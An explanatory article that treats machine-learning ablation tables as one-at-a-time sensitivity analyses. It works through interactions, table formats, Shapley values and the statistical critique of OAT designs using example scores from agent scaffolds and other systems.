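# Ablation studies in machine learning as one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis

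## What ablation studies and sensitivity analyses do

An ablation study is an experiment that removes or changes parts of a system to see how its performance changes. Such studies are routine in machine learning, where programs learn from data. A typical paper presents a new system and a table comparing its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) with the scores of older systems. A second, smaller table usually gives the ablation results. For each row, the researchers switched off one part of the new system, left everything else unchanged, reran the benchmark and recorded how far the score fell.

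Statisticians call this kind of experiment a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, and many of them distrust it. They developed their criticism for mathematical models in science, engineering and economics, but it also applies to ablation tables because it concerns the design of the experiment.

### Where the word comes from

Biologists ablate an organ or tissue by cutting it out or destroying it, and brain researchers long used this method to work out what a region does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the word to computer programs in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems, published in 1975. *A Framework For Speech Understanding* (Paxton, 1977) describes the goal of such systems as recognising continuous speech about a well-specified task by making heavy use of grammar, meaning and context. This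 requires many cooperating parts. The engineers who built them knew what each part was for but not how much it contributed to overall performance, and removing a part was a way to find out.

Newell's analogy came with the condition that the system must still run when a part is missing. An injured brain goes on producing behaviour, but a program that lacks a module may crash, and a crash scores zero whichever module caused it. Many early AI programs were brittle in this way, so experimenters replaced a module with a simpler one instead of removing it. For instance, they used exhaustive search in place of a sophisticated strategy for choosing what to try next. The condition still matters for language models, where deleting the layer that turns words into numbers makes the score collapse but doesn't show whether that layer is a good one.

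Speech researchers of the same period also ran factorial experiments, which test every combination of settings. Paxton (1976), in *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, tested four design choices, including whether to process an utterance from left to right or outwards from "islands" within it, and whether to use context when setting priorities. Each choice had two options, and Paxton ran each of the 16 combinations on 60 simulated utterances between 0.8 and 2.3 seconds long. He analysed how the choices affected accuracy, processing time and storage, both separately and in combination. The main alternative to removing parts one at a time has therefore been available in AI for about as long as the word "ablation" has.

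### Why papers include one

A new method usually combines several changes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for student researchers in engineering and computer science, gives the example of a new neural architecture introduced with a custom loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) and a data augmentation scheme. The headline score compares the whole combination with an older system, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes. Reviewers ask for ablations to find out whether the novel part matters or whether most of the gain (say, 90%) comes from careful tuning of ordinary parts.

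Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, listed the failure to identify where gains come from as one of four bad habits in the field. They argued that authors too often propose many tweaks at once without proper ablations, when sometimes a single tweak produced the whole improvement. Readers then believe that all the tweaks are necessary. The paper's main example concerns language modelling, where researchers had credited a series of published improvements to complex new architectures. Melis and colleagues showed that the gains came instead from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a researcher fixes before training starts. With equally good tuning, the LSTM, a network design hardly modified since 1997, performed best.

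That example supports ablation studies less cleanly than it first appears to. Tuning deserved the credit that had gone to the architecture, and a table that removed only pieces of the architecture would not have tested tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt also wrote that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method", and that limits on computing power can make it impractical. They pointed to other routes to understanding, such as close study of the test itself. In one set of reading-comprehension questions about news stories, 73% could be answered from a single sentence, which switching parts of a model on and off would not have revealed.

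Still, the basic case for ablations is strong. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) treats an ablation as a controlled experiment. By changing one component and holding the rest fixed, a researcher can attribute an effect to that component. Bista writes, "Without ablations, a complex method may appear to work for the wrong reason." Researchers now expect ablations so widely that planning them has become a test task for AI systems. *AblationBench* (2025) evaluates this automated planning and also includes a survey in which human participants each read a paper's description of its method and proposed up to five ablations. Each proposal had to name a part and say whether to remove, replace or add it.

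### Four ways to lay out the table

In an invented example, a company builds an assistant that answers questions from the company's documents. The engineers have added three components to a language model, where a component is a part or design choice that they can switch on, off or to another setting. Search fetches passages from the documents, memory stores notes on what the assistant has found so far, and a check makes the model review its draft before it answers. The table gives the share of test questions that each version answers correctly.

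| Version | Search | Memory | Check | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | on | on | on | 70 |
| Without search | off | on | on | 47 |
| Without memory | on | off | on | 60 |
| Without check | on | on | off | 64 |
| Search only | on | off | off | 55 |
| Memory only | off | on | off | 41 |
| Check only | off | off | on | 46 |
| Bare model | off | off | off | 40 |
| Full system, simpler search | keyword | on | on | 66 |

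Few papers would print all nine rows. Most authors pick one configuration as the baseline and print only that row and the rows defined as changes to it.

A leave-one-out table has the full system as its baseline and removes one component in each other row. Here it would consist of the first four rows and show drops of 23 points for search, 10 for memory and 6 for the check. *YouRA* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that carries out research, has a table of this type for four components: the layer of external tools, the step in which the agent reflects on results and redesigns its work, the persistent record that the model reads and updates, and a separate high-level controller. The paper compares the full and reduced agents on 30 matched cases, ten tasks with each of three language models. Every removal lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, but the results did not establish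 which of the four components matters most.

An add-one-in table uses the bare model as its baseline, and each row adds a single component. Search raises the score by 15 points, memory by 1, and the check by 6. Removing memory from the full system lowered the score by 10 points, so its measured effect is much smaller here, even though the system and the test questions are the same.

In a cumulative table, each row adds one component to the row before it. Adding search, then memory, then the check to the bare model raises the score from 40 to 55, 64 and 70, for gains of 15, 9 and 6 points. These gains always sum to the total improvement, here 30 points, which is part of the format's appeal. Terminology varies, and Krishnamachari calls a cumulative table "add-one-in", so the rows are a more reliable guide to the format than the label.

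In the last row of the example, the engineers swap the search component for plain keyword matching instead of deleting it, and the score falls by only 4 points, to 66. So 19 of the 23 points that search seemed to add come from having some search at all, and only 4 come from this design. Krishnamachari considers swapping the most rigorous pattern when a component has a natural simpler counterpart. It is also the modern form of the dumb substitutes used to keep brittle programs running.

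### Sensitivity analysis

Modellers outside machine learning face a similar problem. A climate or economic model computes a forecast, called the output, from many inputs, called factors, whose values nobody knows exactly. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in the output. It distinguishes this from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the output is, and criticises modellers for often confusing the two.

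The input space is the set of all possible combinations of factor settings. With two factors it is a plane, with three a cube, and with more a hypercube. If we set aside the keyword variant, the document assistant has three on/off switches, so its input space is the eight corners of a cube.

Local methods measure what happens near one point of this space. The simplest local measure is a derivative, dy/dx: how much the output y changes for a tiny change in the factor x while all other factors stay put. Global methods measure a factor's influence while the other factors also vary. A standard global measure, which Saltelli and colleagues call the first-order sensitivity index, is

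V(E(y | x)) / V(y).

The denominator is the variance of the output when every factor varies. To compute the numerator, one fixes x at one value, averages the output over all the other factors, repeats this for the other values of x, and takes the variance of those averages. The ratio is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could fix x.

With the assistant's check left off, four versions remain, with scores of 40, 55, 41 and 64. If they are weighted equally, the variance of their scores is 100.5. The average score is 40.5 without search and 59.5 with it. The variance of those two averages is 90.25, so search accounts for about 90% of the variance in scores. The same calculation gives about 6% for memory, and the remaining 4% or so comes from the interaction between the two.

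One-at-a-time (OAT) analysis is much more common. The modeller sets all factors to their nominal values (best guesses or defaults), moves one factor to its minimum and maximum, notes the change in the output, and resets the factor before going on to the next. Saltelli and colleagues count this as OAT whether the step is tiny or large. They object to always starting from the same point, because in a space of many dimensions this leaves nearly every combination of values untried. They classify the method of Morris as global, although it also changes one factor at a time, because it does so from many different starting points in the input space.

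Modellers still have understandable reasons for liking OAT. A model is more likely to crash when many factors move together, and modellers trust their baseline and do not want to stray far from it. The result is also easy to interpret, because if only one factor moved, the change in the output must have come from that factor. For a model without randomness, this inference is sound at the nominal point, but the same step might have a different effect elsewhere.

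### Main effects and interactions

In the example, the answer for memory is no. With the check off, memory adds 1 point when search is off (from 40 to 41) and 9 points when search is on (from 55 to 64). A plausible explanation is that notes help little when the assistant has found nothing to write down.

The main effect of a component is the change from switching it on, averaged over all settings of the other components. Here, the main effect of memory is the average of 1 and 9, or 5 points, and the main effect of search is the average of 15 and 23, or 19 points.

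An interaction is the amount by which the joint effect of two or more components differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two components A and B, with f standing for the score, the formula is

f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none).

With search as A and memory as B, this gives 64 − 55 − 41 + 40 = 8. Together the two components raise the score by 24 points, but their separate gains of 15 and 1 add up to 16. The other 8 points are the interaction, which is also the source of the 4% of variance that neither component could account for alone. (Some statistics textbooks define the interaction as half this difference.) If the interaction is zero, each component adds the same amount to the score whether or not the other is present. A negative interaction means that the components overlap. For example, two safety filters that catch mostly the same errors would each be useful alone, but the second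 would add little to the first.

For a system made of components A and B, computing their interaction takes four scores: f(AB), f(A), f(B) and f(none). A leave-one-out table lacks only f(none), while an add-one-in table lacks f(AB) unless it also includes the full system's score.

### An ablation table is an OAT design

The two vocabularies now match up term by term.

| Ablation study | Sensitivity analysis |
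|---|---|
| Component | Factor |
| Benchmark score | Output |
| Full system | Nominal point |
| One row of a leave-one-out table | One OAT step |
| All versions one could build | Input space |

An add-one-in table is also an OAT design, with the bare system as its nominal point. A cumulative table differs slightly because each row starts from the system in the previous row. It still changes one component at a time, but follows a single path through the input space.

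Ablation studies differ from the usual one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis in two ways. A climate modeller varies a factor because its true value is unknown, whereas an engineer chooses whether to include the search component and removes it to measure what it contributes. The nominal point also differs. Saltelli and colleagues place it at the centre of the cube, where each factor can move in both directions, while a full system with on/off components is at a corner. The main objection still applies to ablation tables, because single steps from a corner reveal no more about the joint effect of two changes than single steps from the centre do.

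Machine-learning authors often use "sensitivity analysis" more narrowly than statisticians do, which can hide its connection to ablation. Bista uses "ablation" for removing or replacing a component, such as a safety layer, and "sensitivity analysis" for varying a number, such as the margin within which that layer intervenes. Statisticians would call both changes to a factor, and both are OAT if the researcher makes them one at a time from a fixed baseline. Krishnamachari also covers one-factor-at-a-time sweeps and ablations in separate chapters, and warns in the chapter on sweeps that they cannot detect interactions. If one scheduling policy beats another only when load is high and job sizes vary widely, a sweep over load with uniform job sizes will miss the advantage, and so will a sweep over job sizes at low load.

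According to Krishnamachari's chapter on ablations, a clean ablation supports the claim that a component contributes a certain percentage on a certain benchmark. It does not establish that the component would help on a different benchmark, that the components are independent, or that nothing else could be removed from the system without harm. The chapter describes ablations as "evidence about the contribution of components, not proof of design optimality". These limits all concern points in the input space that the ablation table does not cover. The benchmark is also a factor, and the ablation holds it at one value. Judging independence requires testing versions with two or more parts missing, and one of those versions may work as well as the full system.

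## Identify which comparisons the table makes

Each row of an ablation table reports a difference between two versions of a system. The first step in reading the table is to find its baseline and write down both versions for every row, because the row labels rarely identify both. For example, "Reflection: +0.05" could describe adding reflection to a bare model or removing it from a finished agent with four other components.

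A little notation helps. Let C be the set of components that are already on, and let f be the score. The effect of adding component i is then

f(C with i) − f(C),

and it depends on C as well as on i. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, use this quantity to work out how much each part of an investment process contributed to a fund's return. They call it the lift, and they describe its dependence on C as "the crux of the problem".

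The scores of the bare and full systems alone can't show whether a component helps. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a system that plans ablations on behalf of AI research agents. In the document assistant without its check, the bare model scored 40, search alone scored 55, and search and memory together scored 64, so adding memory to search raised the score by 9 points. If search alone had scored 70, adding memory would have lowered the score by 6 points, but the two published scores would still have been 40 and 64.

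The signs also need checking, because papers subtract in different directions. *YouRA* subtracts the full agent's score from the reduced agent's, so its useful components have negative numbers. Below, every difference is the score with the component minus the score without it, and a positive number means the component helped.

### An experiment with all 32 versions

Most papers publish too few scores for anyone to check one kind of ablation table against another. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, published enough. The experiment concerns the scaffold of a question-answering agent, meaning the prompts, tools and memory around its language model. The model is Llama-3.1-8B, a small one by current standards, and the scaffold has five components:

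- Planning (P) tells the model to plan its information gathering before each action.
- Tool use (T) describes three commands, for searching, for looking up a keyword and for submitting a final answer.
- Memory (M) tells the model to keep track of confirmed facts, past searches and missing information.
- Structured reasoning (SR) asks for the evidence, the gaps in it, a chain of reasoning and the next step.
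- Reflection (R) has the model ask itself after each observation whether it learned anything useful.

Each component is a block of 258 to 447 characters in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the question. Removing a component means deleting a short paragraph, without retraining the model.

Liu ran all 32 (2⁵) combinations of the five on/off switches. Each agent answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, with up to four reasoning steps per question. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words). The table below lists the scores, with tool use in the columns and the other four components in the rows.

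| Other components | Without tool use | With tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.284 |
| P | 0.010 | 0.204 |
| M | 0.075 | 0.180 |
| SR | 0.099 | 0.217 |
| R | 0.050 | 0.212 |
| P, M | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| P, SR | 0.034 | 0.147 |
| P, R | 0.037 | 0.160 |
| M, SR | 0.042 | 0.183 |
| M, R | 0.068 | 0.204 |
| SR, R | 0.054 | 0.271 |
| P, M, SR | 0.016 | 0.210 |
| P, M, R | 0.032 | 0.142 |
| P, SR, R | 0.049 | 0.254 |
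| M, SR, R | 0.044 | 0.213 |
| P, M, SR, R | 0.027 | 0.210 |

Every agent with tool use scores higher (at least 0.142) than every agent without it (at most 0.099). The agent with only tool use scores highest, at 0.284, while the full agent with all five components scores 0.210. Liu's paper is mainly about this second finding, because developers tend to assume that adding components to a scaffold makes it better.

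### Three tables from the same scores

Each column of numbers below is an ablation table that a paper about this agent could have printed. The first is leave-one-out, the next is add-one-in, and the last uses the agent with only tool use as its baseline. The differences come from subtracting Liu's published scores from one another, and Liu doesn't present them in this form.

| Component | Removed from the full agent (0.210) | Added to the bare model (0.047) | Added to tool use alone (0.284) |
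|---|---|---|---|
| T | +0.183 | +0.237 | |
| SR | +0.068 | +0.052 | −0.067 |
| R | 0.000 | +0.003 | −0.072 |
| P | −0.003 | −0.037 | −0.080 |
| M | −0.044 | +0.028 | −0.104 |

All of these scores come from one seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run, so they can't show which differences are real. A gap of 0.003 on 100 questions is probably noise, and some of the larger gaps may be too. Liu also ran 16 of the configurations with ten seeds each. For now we can treat the scores as exact, because we are only identifying which comparisons each table makes.

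Engineers who saw only the leave-one-out table would keep tool use and structured reasoning, and would probably delete memory. Engineers who saw only the add-one-in table would rank memory third and blame planning instead. If they started from an agent that could already use tools, they would add nothing, because all four remaining components lower its score.

Structured reasoning looks especially odd. It is worth +0.068, +0.052 or −0.067 depending on the table, and a reader who came across all three figures might suspect a bug. Writing out the subtractions removes the mystery:

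- Removed from the full agent: f(P, T, M, SR, R) − f(P, T, M, R) = 0.210 − 0.142 = +0.068
- Added to the bare model: f(SR) − f(none) = 0.099 − 0.047 = +0.052
- Added to tool use alone: f(T, SR) − f(T) = 0.217 − 0.284 = −0.067

These three lines involve six different agents. Their results would have to agree only if structured reasoning had the same effect regardless of which other components were switched on. Each line correctly answers a different question: whether to remove structured reasoning from the finished agent, whether to choose it as the only component, and whether to add it to an agent that can already search.

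Each row of the leave-one-out table gives the effect of deleting one component from the full agent, which may differ from the effect of deleting it after other components are gone. The full agent scores 0.210. Deleting reflection alone leaves that score unchanged, deleting planning alone raises it by 0.003, and deleting memory alone raises it by 0.044. With all three deleted, the agent has only tool use and structured reasoning and scores 0.217, although adding the three separate changes to the full agent's score would give about 0.257. Deleting just planning and memory raises the score to 0.271, and deleting reflection from that smaller agent lowers it by 0.054.

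The rows don't divide up the total improvement either. The full agent scores 0.163 more than the bare model, but the leave-one-out effects sum to 0.204 and the add-one-in effects to 0.283, so it makes no sense to express either set as percentages of the gain. Moehle and colleagues give an example in which two features do the same job, so having either one or both raises performance from 0 to 1. The add-one-in effect of each feature is 1, for a total of 2. The leave-one-out effect of each is 0, because the other feature still does the job. A reader of the leave-one-out table might therefore remove both features, which would return performance to 0.

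### Cumulative tables depend on the order

A cumulative table avoids the problem with sums, but the credit for each component depends on when it is added. Liu's scores are enough to build a cumulative table for any order of the five components. Here are three of the possible orders.

| Component | Order T, SR, R, M, P | Order SR, R, T, P, M | Order M, T, SR, P, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | +0.237 | +0.217 | +0.105 |
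| SR | −0.067 | +0.052 | +0.003 |
| R | +0.054 | −0.045 | 0.000 |
| M | −0.058 | −0.044 | +0.028 |
| P | −0.003 | −0.017 | +0.027 |
| Total | +0.163 | +0.163 | +0.163 |

Adding reflection raises the score by 0.054 when the system already has tool use and structured reasoning, but lowers it by 0.045 when the system has only structured reasoning. The start and end points are the same, and so are the 100 questions.

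The last order, M, T, SR, P, R, is the only one of the 120 possible orders in which no step lowers the score. The printed table would run 0.047, 0.075, 0.180, 0.183, 0.210, 0.210, and every component would appear to help or do no harm. The table would leave out the best agent in the experiment, which has tool use alone and scores 0.284. Developers who add parts as they think of them, and keep whatever doesn't hurt, will tend to produce such a table without any intent to cheat.

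Banks run into the same difficulty when a loss forecast misses and they want to know which component model caused the error. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, describe the usual method, called walk analysis. The analyst starts from the forecast, replaces one predicted quantity at a time with its actual value, and notes the change at each step. In their toy example, a model predicts a price of $2 and sales of 16 units, for revenue of $32. The actual price was $1 and the actual volume 10 units, for revenue of $10, so the forecast is $22 too high. Whichever quantity the analyst corrects first gets the larger share of this gap. Correcting price first attributes $16 to price and $6 to volume, while correcting volume first attributes $12 to volume and $10 to price.

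Relative to the actual values, the price error alone would add 1 × 10 = $10 of revenue, and the volume error alone would add 6 × 1 = $6. The other 1 × 6 = $6 is the interaction, which arises only because both errors are present at once. A walk gives the whole interaction to whichever quantity the analyst corrects first. If an ablation table instead starts from a bare system and adds two components, the interaction goes to the one added last, because only then are both present.

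Published cumulative tables seldom come with a second order to compare. *VL-OrdinalFormer* is a system that grades knee osteoarthritis from images, and *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026) has a typical example:

| Configuration | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.15 | 68.60 |
| + class weighting | 66.4 | 63.6 |
| + distillation from a vision-language model | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| + test-time augmentation and tuned thresholds | 67.8 | 67.0 |
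| + ensemble of five models | 70.29 | 69.80 |

The accompanying text attributes the largest improvements to the ensemble and the "calibrated ordinal decoding", and concludes that the components complement each other. The ensemble produced the largest gain, 2.49 points of accuracy, but it was added last. An ensemble of five baseline models, without the other additions, might have gained as much or more, but the table has no such row. The table also doesn't support the conclusion that the components complement each other, since it doesn't show what they achieve separately.

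Test-time augmentation, which usually means combining predictions for several altered copies of an image, shares a row with the tuned thresholds, so the table can't separate their effects. The claim that each component brings consistent gains holds only for accuracy. Macro F1, which gives every severity grade equal weight, fell by 5 points when class weighting was added and rose above its starting value only with the ensemble.

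### What "off" means

So far, each component has been simply on or off. In practice, the reader also has to find out what the system contained when a component was "off", because the table compares that version with the one where the component was on.

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules and tests all 16 combinations of on and off. The model under test runs each module that is on, and a small default model, Llama3-8b-instruct, runs each module that is off. The result for planning therefore measures how much better the tested model plans than the small one, not whether an agent needs a planning module. The same distinction applies to the document assistant, where deleting search made a difference of 23 points and replacing it with keyword matching made a difference of 4.

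*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter that helps coding agents write input files for scientific simulators. Turning a component off removes it entirely, but two of the four components run the same file check. The agent can call one while drafting, and the other runs automatically whenever the agent tries to finish. Removing the optional check from the full adapter leaves the compulsory one in place, so that row measures the value of checking early. Measuring the value of checking at all would require a version with neither component.

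For a component inside a neural network, "off" can mean that researchers disabled it after training or that they trained a new network without it. Researchers call both experiments ablations. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compares the two on simulated genomic sequences, where the component was a set of blocks that let the network use information from further away. Disabling the blocks in a trained network lowered accuracy by 0.3511, which is 8.3 times the 0.0423 drop when a network was trained without them. Much of the difference arises because a network trained without the blocks can learn to manage without them.

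The block for Liu's tool-use component describes both the search commands and the command for submitting a final answer. Agents without tool use had neither, which Liu names as a limitation that partly explains their near-zero scores. The +0.237 for tool use in the add-one-in table therefore combines the benefit of being able to search with the benefit of knowing how to submit an answer, and no subtraction among the 32 scores can separate the two.

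The other four components also depend on tool use, as their wording shows. The planning block has the model look for the most efficient way to find missing information, and the reflection block includes the question "Should I search differently?" A model with no search command can't act on either. Wang and colleagues designed DAGLoop for this situation. In their example, one design decision builds a representation of the data and another adds a training objective that uses it. Testing the objective without the representation is pointless, and judging the representation only by its effect on the score may be unfair, because its purpose is to make the objective possible.

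DAGLoop therefore records each decision's prerequisites and keeps them on in both versions. To test an objective that depends on a representation, it compares the two together with the representation alone. It judges the representation by whether it has the property the objective needs. If several decisions work only together, it tests and credits them as a group. By this rule, tool use is a prerequisite for at least planning and reflection in Liu's agent. The add-one-in table from the bare model therefore tests those two where they had little chance to work, and the column with tool use already on is more informative.

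### Shapley values average over all orders

If the credit depends on the order, an obvious remedy is to average it over every order. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. For Liu's five components, this means building all 120 cumulative tables and averaging each component's 120 credits. Mei and Lin recommend the same for bank forecasts. In their toy example, price gets the average of $16 and $10, or $13, and volume gets the average of $6 and $12, or $9.

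With five components, Reflection joins first in 24 of the 120 orders, second in another 24, and so on. Calculated from Liu's scores, its average effect is +0.003 when it joins first, −0.024 second, +0.014 third, +0.028 fourth, and 0.000 last. The mean of these five numbers is +0.004, the Shapley value that Liu reports. The first number is Reflection's entry in the add-one-in table and the last is its entry in the leave-one-out table, so each has a weight of one fifth in the Shapley value.

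Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, shows that two methods climate scientists had used separately both calculate Shapley values. One averages a factor's effect over all the paths from the unchanged climate to the fully changed one. The other calculates each interaction and divides it equally among the factors involved. In the document assistant with its check off, memory alone adds 1 point, and its interaction with search adds 8. An add-one-in row gives memory none of the interaction (1 point), a leave-one-out row gives it all 8 points (9 points), and the Shapley value gives it half (5 points).

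The Shapley value equals the main effect when there are only two components, but can differ from it when there are more. This is because the main effect weights all settings of the other components equally, while averaging over orders gives extra weight to systems with almost none or almost all of the other components. In Liu's data, Reflection has a main effect of +0.006 and a Shapley value of +0.004.

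Shapley values add up to the total change. They also give identical components equal values, so the two identical features of Moehle and colleagues would get 0.5 each. The table below gives Liu's Shapley values, followed by the range of effects behind each one. Each component could join any of 16 sets of other components.

| Component | Shapley value | Lowest effect | Highest effect | Sets where it helps (of 16) |
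|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | +0.177 | +0.105 | +0.237 | 16 |
| SR | +0.028 | −0.067 | +0.094 | 11 |
| R | +0.004 | −0.072 | +0.107 | 10 |
| M | −0.016 | −0.104 | +0.063 | 3 |
| P | −0.029 | −0.080 | +0.027 | 1 |

The average is a fair summary for tool use, which helps in every setting, by between 0.105 and 0.237. It is close to useless for reflection. The average of +0.004 suggests that reflection does nothing, but it lowers the score by 0.072 when added to tool use alone and raises it by 0.107 when added to planning, tool use and structured reasoning. Removing reflection because of its Shapley value could therefore help or hurt a lot, depending on the rest of the agent. In *HyperSHAP*, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) apply Shapley values to the settings of learning algorithms. They point out that these values give no insight into interactions and recommend calculating the interactions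 as well.

Planning is nearly the reverse case. It lowers the score in 15 of the 16 settings, so its negative average is representative. It raises the score only when added to tool use, memory and structured reasoning. Only one order of adding the components has no downward step, and it adds planning at that same point, so the most flattering cumulative table would show planning as a gain.

Averages can also make unlike components look the same. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function X1 + 2·X2·X3, with each input going from 0 to 1. All three inputs get a Shapley value of 1. With all three on, switching off X1 lowers the output by 1, while switching off X2 or X3 lowers it by 2. With all three off, switching on X2 alone adds nothing. Someone deciding what to remove from a finished system like this one needs the leave-one-out losses (1, 2 and 2) rather than the Shapley values.

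Percentages of Shapley values also need care. Liu writes that tool use captures 70% of the total scaffold value, which is its Shapley value divided by the sum of the absolute values of all five. Tool use contributes 0.177, or about 109% of the actual improvement of 0.163, and the other four components together have a negative contribution.

A Shapley value averages over many comparisons, but it still has a baseline, like a row in a table. Wever and colleagues note that the choice of baseline strongly affects the result. Liu's averages start from the bare model, so in half of the 120 orders reflection is added before tool use, when the agent can neither search nor properly submit an answer. If tool use is always on and the average covers only the 24 orders of the other four components, the values calculated from Liu's scores become +0.012 for structured reasoning, −0.007 for reflection, −0.035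 for planning and −0.044 for memory. The value for reflection changes sign, and memory replaces planning as the most harmful component.

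## Count the combinations that were never tested

Liu's experiment is unusual because it tests every version of the agent. A leave-one-out table for the same agent would have had six rows, leaving the other 26 versions untested. Critics of OAT analysis object mainly to such omissions. A reader can count the untested combinations in any ablation table within a minute, but deciding how much they matter takes more thought.

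### The sphere inside the cube

The best-known form of the objection is geometric. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, presented it as a "convincing and possibly definitive argument against OAT". It applies to models whose factors can take any value within a range:

1. Rescale each factor so that its range runs from 0 to 1. With k factors, the input space is a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.
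2. Place the nominal point at the centre, where every factor equals ½.
3. Move one factor. It can travel at most ½ in either direction before it reaches a face of the cube, so every OAT point lies within ½ of the centre.
4. The points within ½ of the centre form a sphere that just touches each face. OAT points never leave this sphere, while the corners of the cube lie well outside it. A corner is √k/2 from the centre, which is 0.87 for three factors and 1.58 for ten.
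5. Divide the volume of the sphere by the volume of the cube, which is 1.

The result is

π^(k/2) / (2^k Γ(k/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For ten factors, Γ(6) is 5! = 120, and the formula gives 306 / (1,024 × 120), or about 0.0025. For two factors the sphere (then a circle) fills 0.785 of the space, and for three it fills 0.524. With ten factors, a combination picked at random has only about a 1 in 400 chance of lying as close to the centre as every OAT point does.

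Even the sphere overstates what OAT covers. OAT moves only one factor at a time, so its points all lie on k lines that cross at the sphere's centre. For this reason, *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, describes the ten-factor ratio of 0.0025 as "a very generous upper bound estimate". *The Beginning and the End* (Vidal, 2013) illustrates the gap with two factors that can each be low, nominal or high. OAT reaches 5 of the 9 combinations and misses the four corners. With ten such factors, it reaches 21 of 59,049.

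Vidal uses the argument against claims that the universe is fine-tuned for life. Those claims usually rest on changing one physical constant at a time and finding that life becomes impossible. With 31 constants, the sphere fills about 4.56 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the cube. Vidal cites the physicist Victor Stenger, who argues that changing a second constant can often make up for a change in the first. A search that changes one constant at a time will never find such pairs. Vidal admits that the calculation needs upper and lower limits for every constant, and that nobody has good grounds for choosing them.

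The percentages also sound more exact than they are. Saltelli and colleagues write that OAT in ten dimensions leaves over 99.75% of the space "totally unexplored". But any finite set of points has zero volume, even 10,000 random points, so by volume every method leaves the whole space unexplored. The sphere measures how far from the centre the points can lie, and other shapes could be drawn around them. The smallest convex shape containing the cross has 1/k! of the cube's volume, which is one sixth for three factors and about one part in 3.6 million for ten. Neither figure estimates how wrong an OAT result is likely to be.

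### The count for on/off components

The volumes don't apply to ablation tables, so it would be a mistake to quote the 99.75% figure for an ablation of ten components. When each component is either on or off, every version of the system is at a corner of the cube, and there is no centre to start from. All the corners lie outside the sphere, so a leave-one-out table consists entirely of points that OAT in the geometric argument cannot reach.

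For these systems, we can count versions instead of measuring volume. With k components there are 2^k versions, and an OAT table covers k + 1 of them: the baseline and one version for each component.

| Components | Versions in an OAT table | Possible versions | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 19% |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 0.002% |

The count is the same for leave-one-out tables, add-one-in tables and cumulative tables that add one component per row. Publishing both a leave-one-out and an add-one-in table for five components would cover 12 of the 32 versions. If a component has more than two settings, the number of versions is the product of each component's number of settings. For example, if the document assistant's search can be off, keyword or full, the assistant has 12 versions, and an OAT table that starts from the full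 system covers five of them.

The tested versions are also very similar to one another, because each row of a leave-one-out table describes a system with at most one component missing. Of the 1,024 versions of a ten-component system, 672 lack four, five or six components, so most versions are very different from any in the table.

In Liu's data, two of the 26 agents missing from the leave-one-out table score higher than any agent in it. One has only tool use, and the other has tool use, structured reasoning and reflection.

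### How often modellers rely on OAT

In a 2019 systematic review, Saltelli and colleagues measured how common OAT is outside machine learning. They searched Scopus for English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They took the 20 most cited articles from each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that a field's typical work is unlikely to be more rigorous than its most cited papers. The lists overlapped because many articles belong to several areas. The team read 324 papers and discarded 44, some because they varied only one factor, leaving 280.

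The reviewers classified each analysis as OAT or global. They also noted whether the model was linear, meaning each factor changes the output at a constant rate regardless of the other factors' values.

The abstract reports that 42% of highly cited papers fail to explore the input space properly. This matches the paper's counts by subject area, in which 215 of the 512 analyses classified as OAT or global were OAT. These counts include a paper once for each area it belongs to. Among all the reviewed papers, including those with an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis, 34% used OAT and 41% used a global method.

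Whether OAT was a mistake depends on whether the model was linear. Saltelli and colleagues found that 57 of the 280 papers (20%) used OAT on a model that was clearly not linear. In another 125, it was unclear either which method was used or whether the model was linear. Counting those as flawed too raises the share to 65%. The 20% figure is the firmest, because it includes only papers in which the reviewers could identify both the method and the problem with it.

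Practice varied widely between disciplines. The table gives the review's counts for some of them, with the OAT share calculated from those counts.

| Subject area | OAT | Global | OAT share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | 4 | 13 | 24% |
| Immunology and microbiology | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Engineering | 16 | 38 | 30% |
| Computer science | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| Environmental science | 22 | 31 | 42% |
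| Medicine | 30 | 26 | 54% |
| Earth science | 13 | 11 | 54% |
| Economics and finance | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Business and management | 7 | 4 | 64% |

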